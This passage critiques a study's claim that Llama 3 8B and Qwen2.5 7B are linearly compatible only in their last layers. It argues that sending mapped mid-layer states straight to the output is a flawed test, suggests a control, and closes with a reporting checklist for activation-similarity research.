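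The study also fitted maps between earlier layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy on MMLU was 0% up to three-quarters of the way through the network and reached 58% to 70% only at the end. The study concludes that models are linearly compatible only in their last one or two layers.

The description suggests that the mapped states went straight to the output layer. If so, the design doesn't support that conclusion, because a model's own middle-layer states would often fail there too, since the later layers haven't processed them. A fairer test would insert the mapped state at the matching layer and let the remaining layers run. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* did this with its own maps. A simple control would be to send the receiving model's own middle-layer state directly to its output layer.

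### Reporting checklist

- The claim, and the main setting chosen before the first scores
- The exact models and layers, and what "layer 0" means
- The source of the texts, how the researcher selected them, their lengths in bytes and how they end
- The pairing rule, and the share of tokens kept for each model
- The positions left out, and any cutoff for outliers
- The pooling rule, and how many states each average contains
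- The measure, with its centring, bias correction, distance and k
- The number of rows, the number of separate texts, and each model's effective dimension
- The shuffled scores, with what moved together in each shuffle
- The results of the four controls
- Every valid setting, including the ones that weaken the claim
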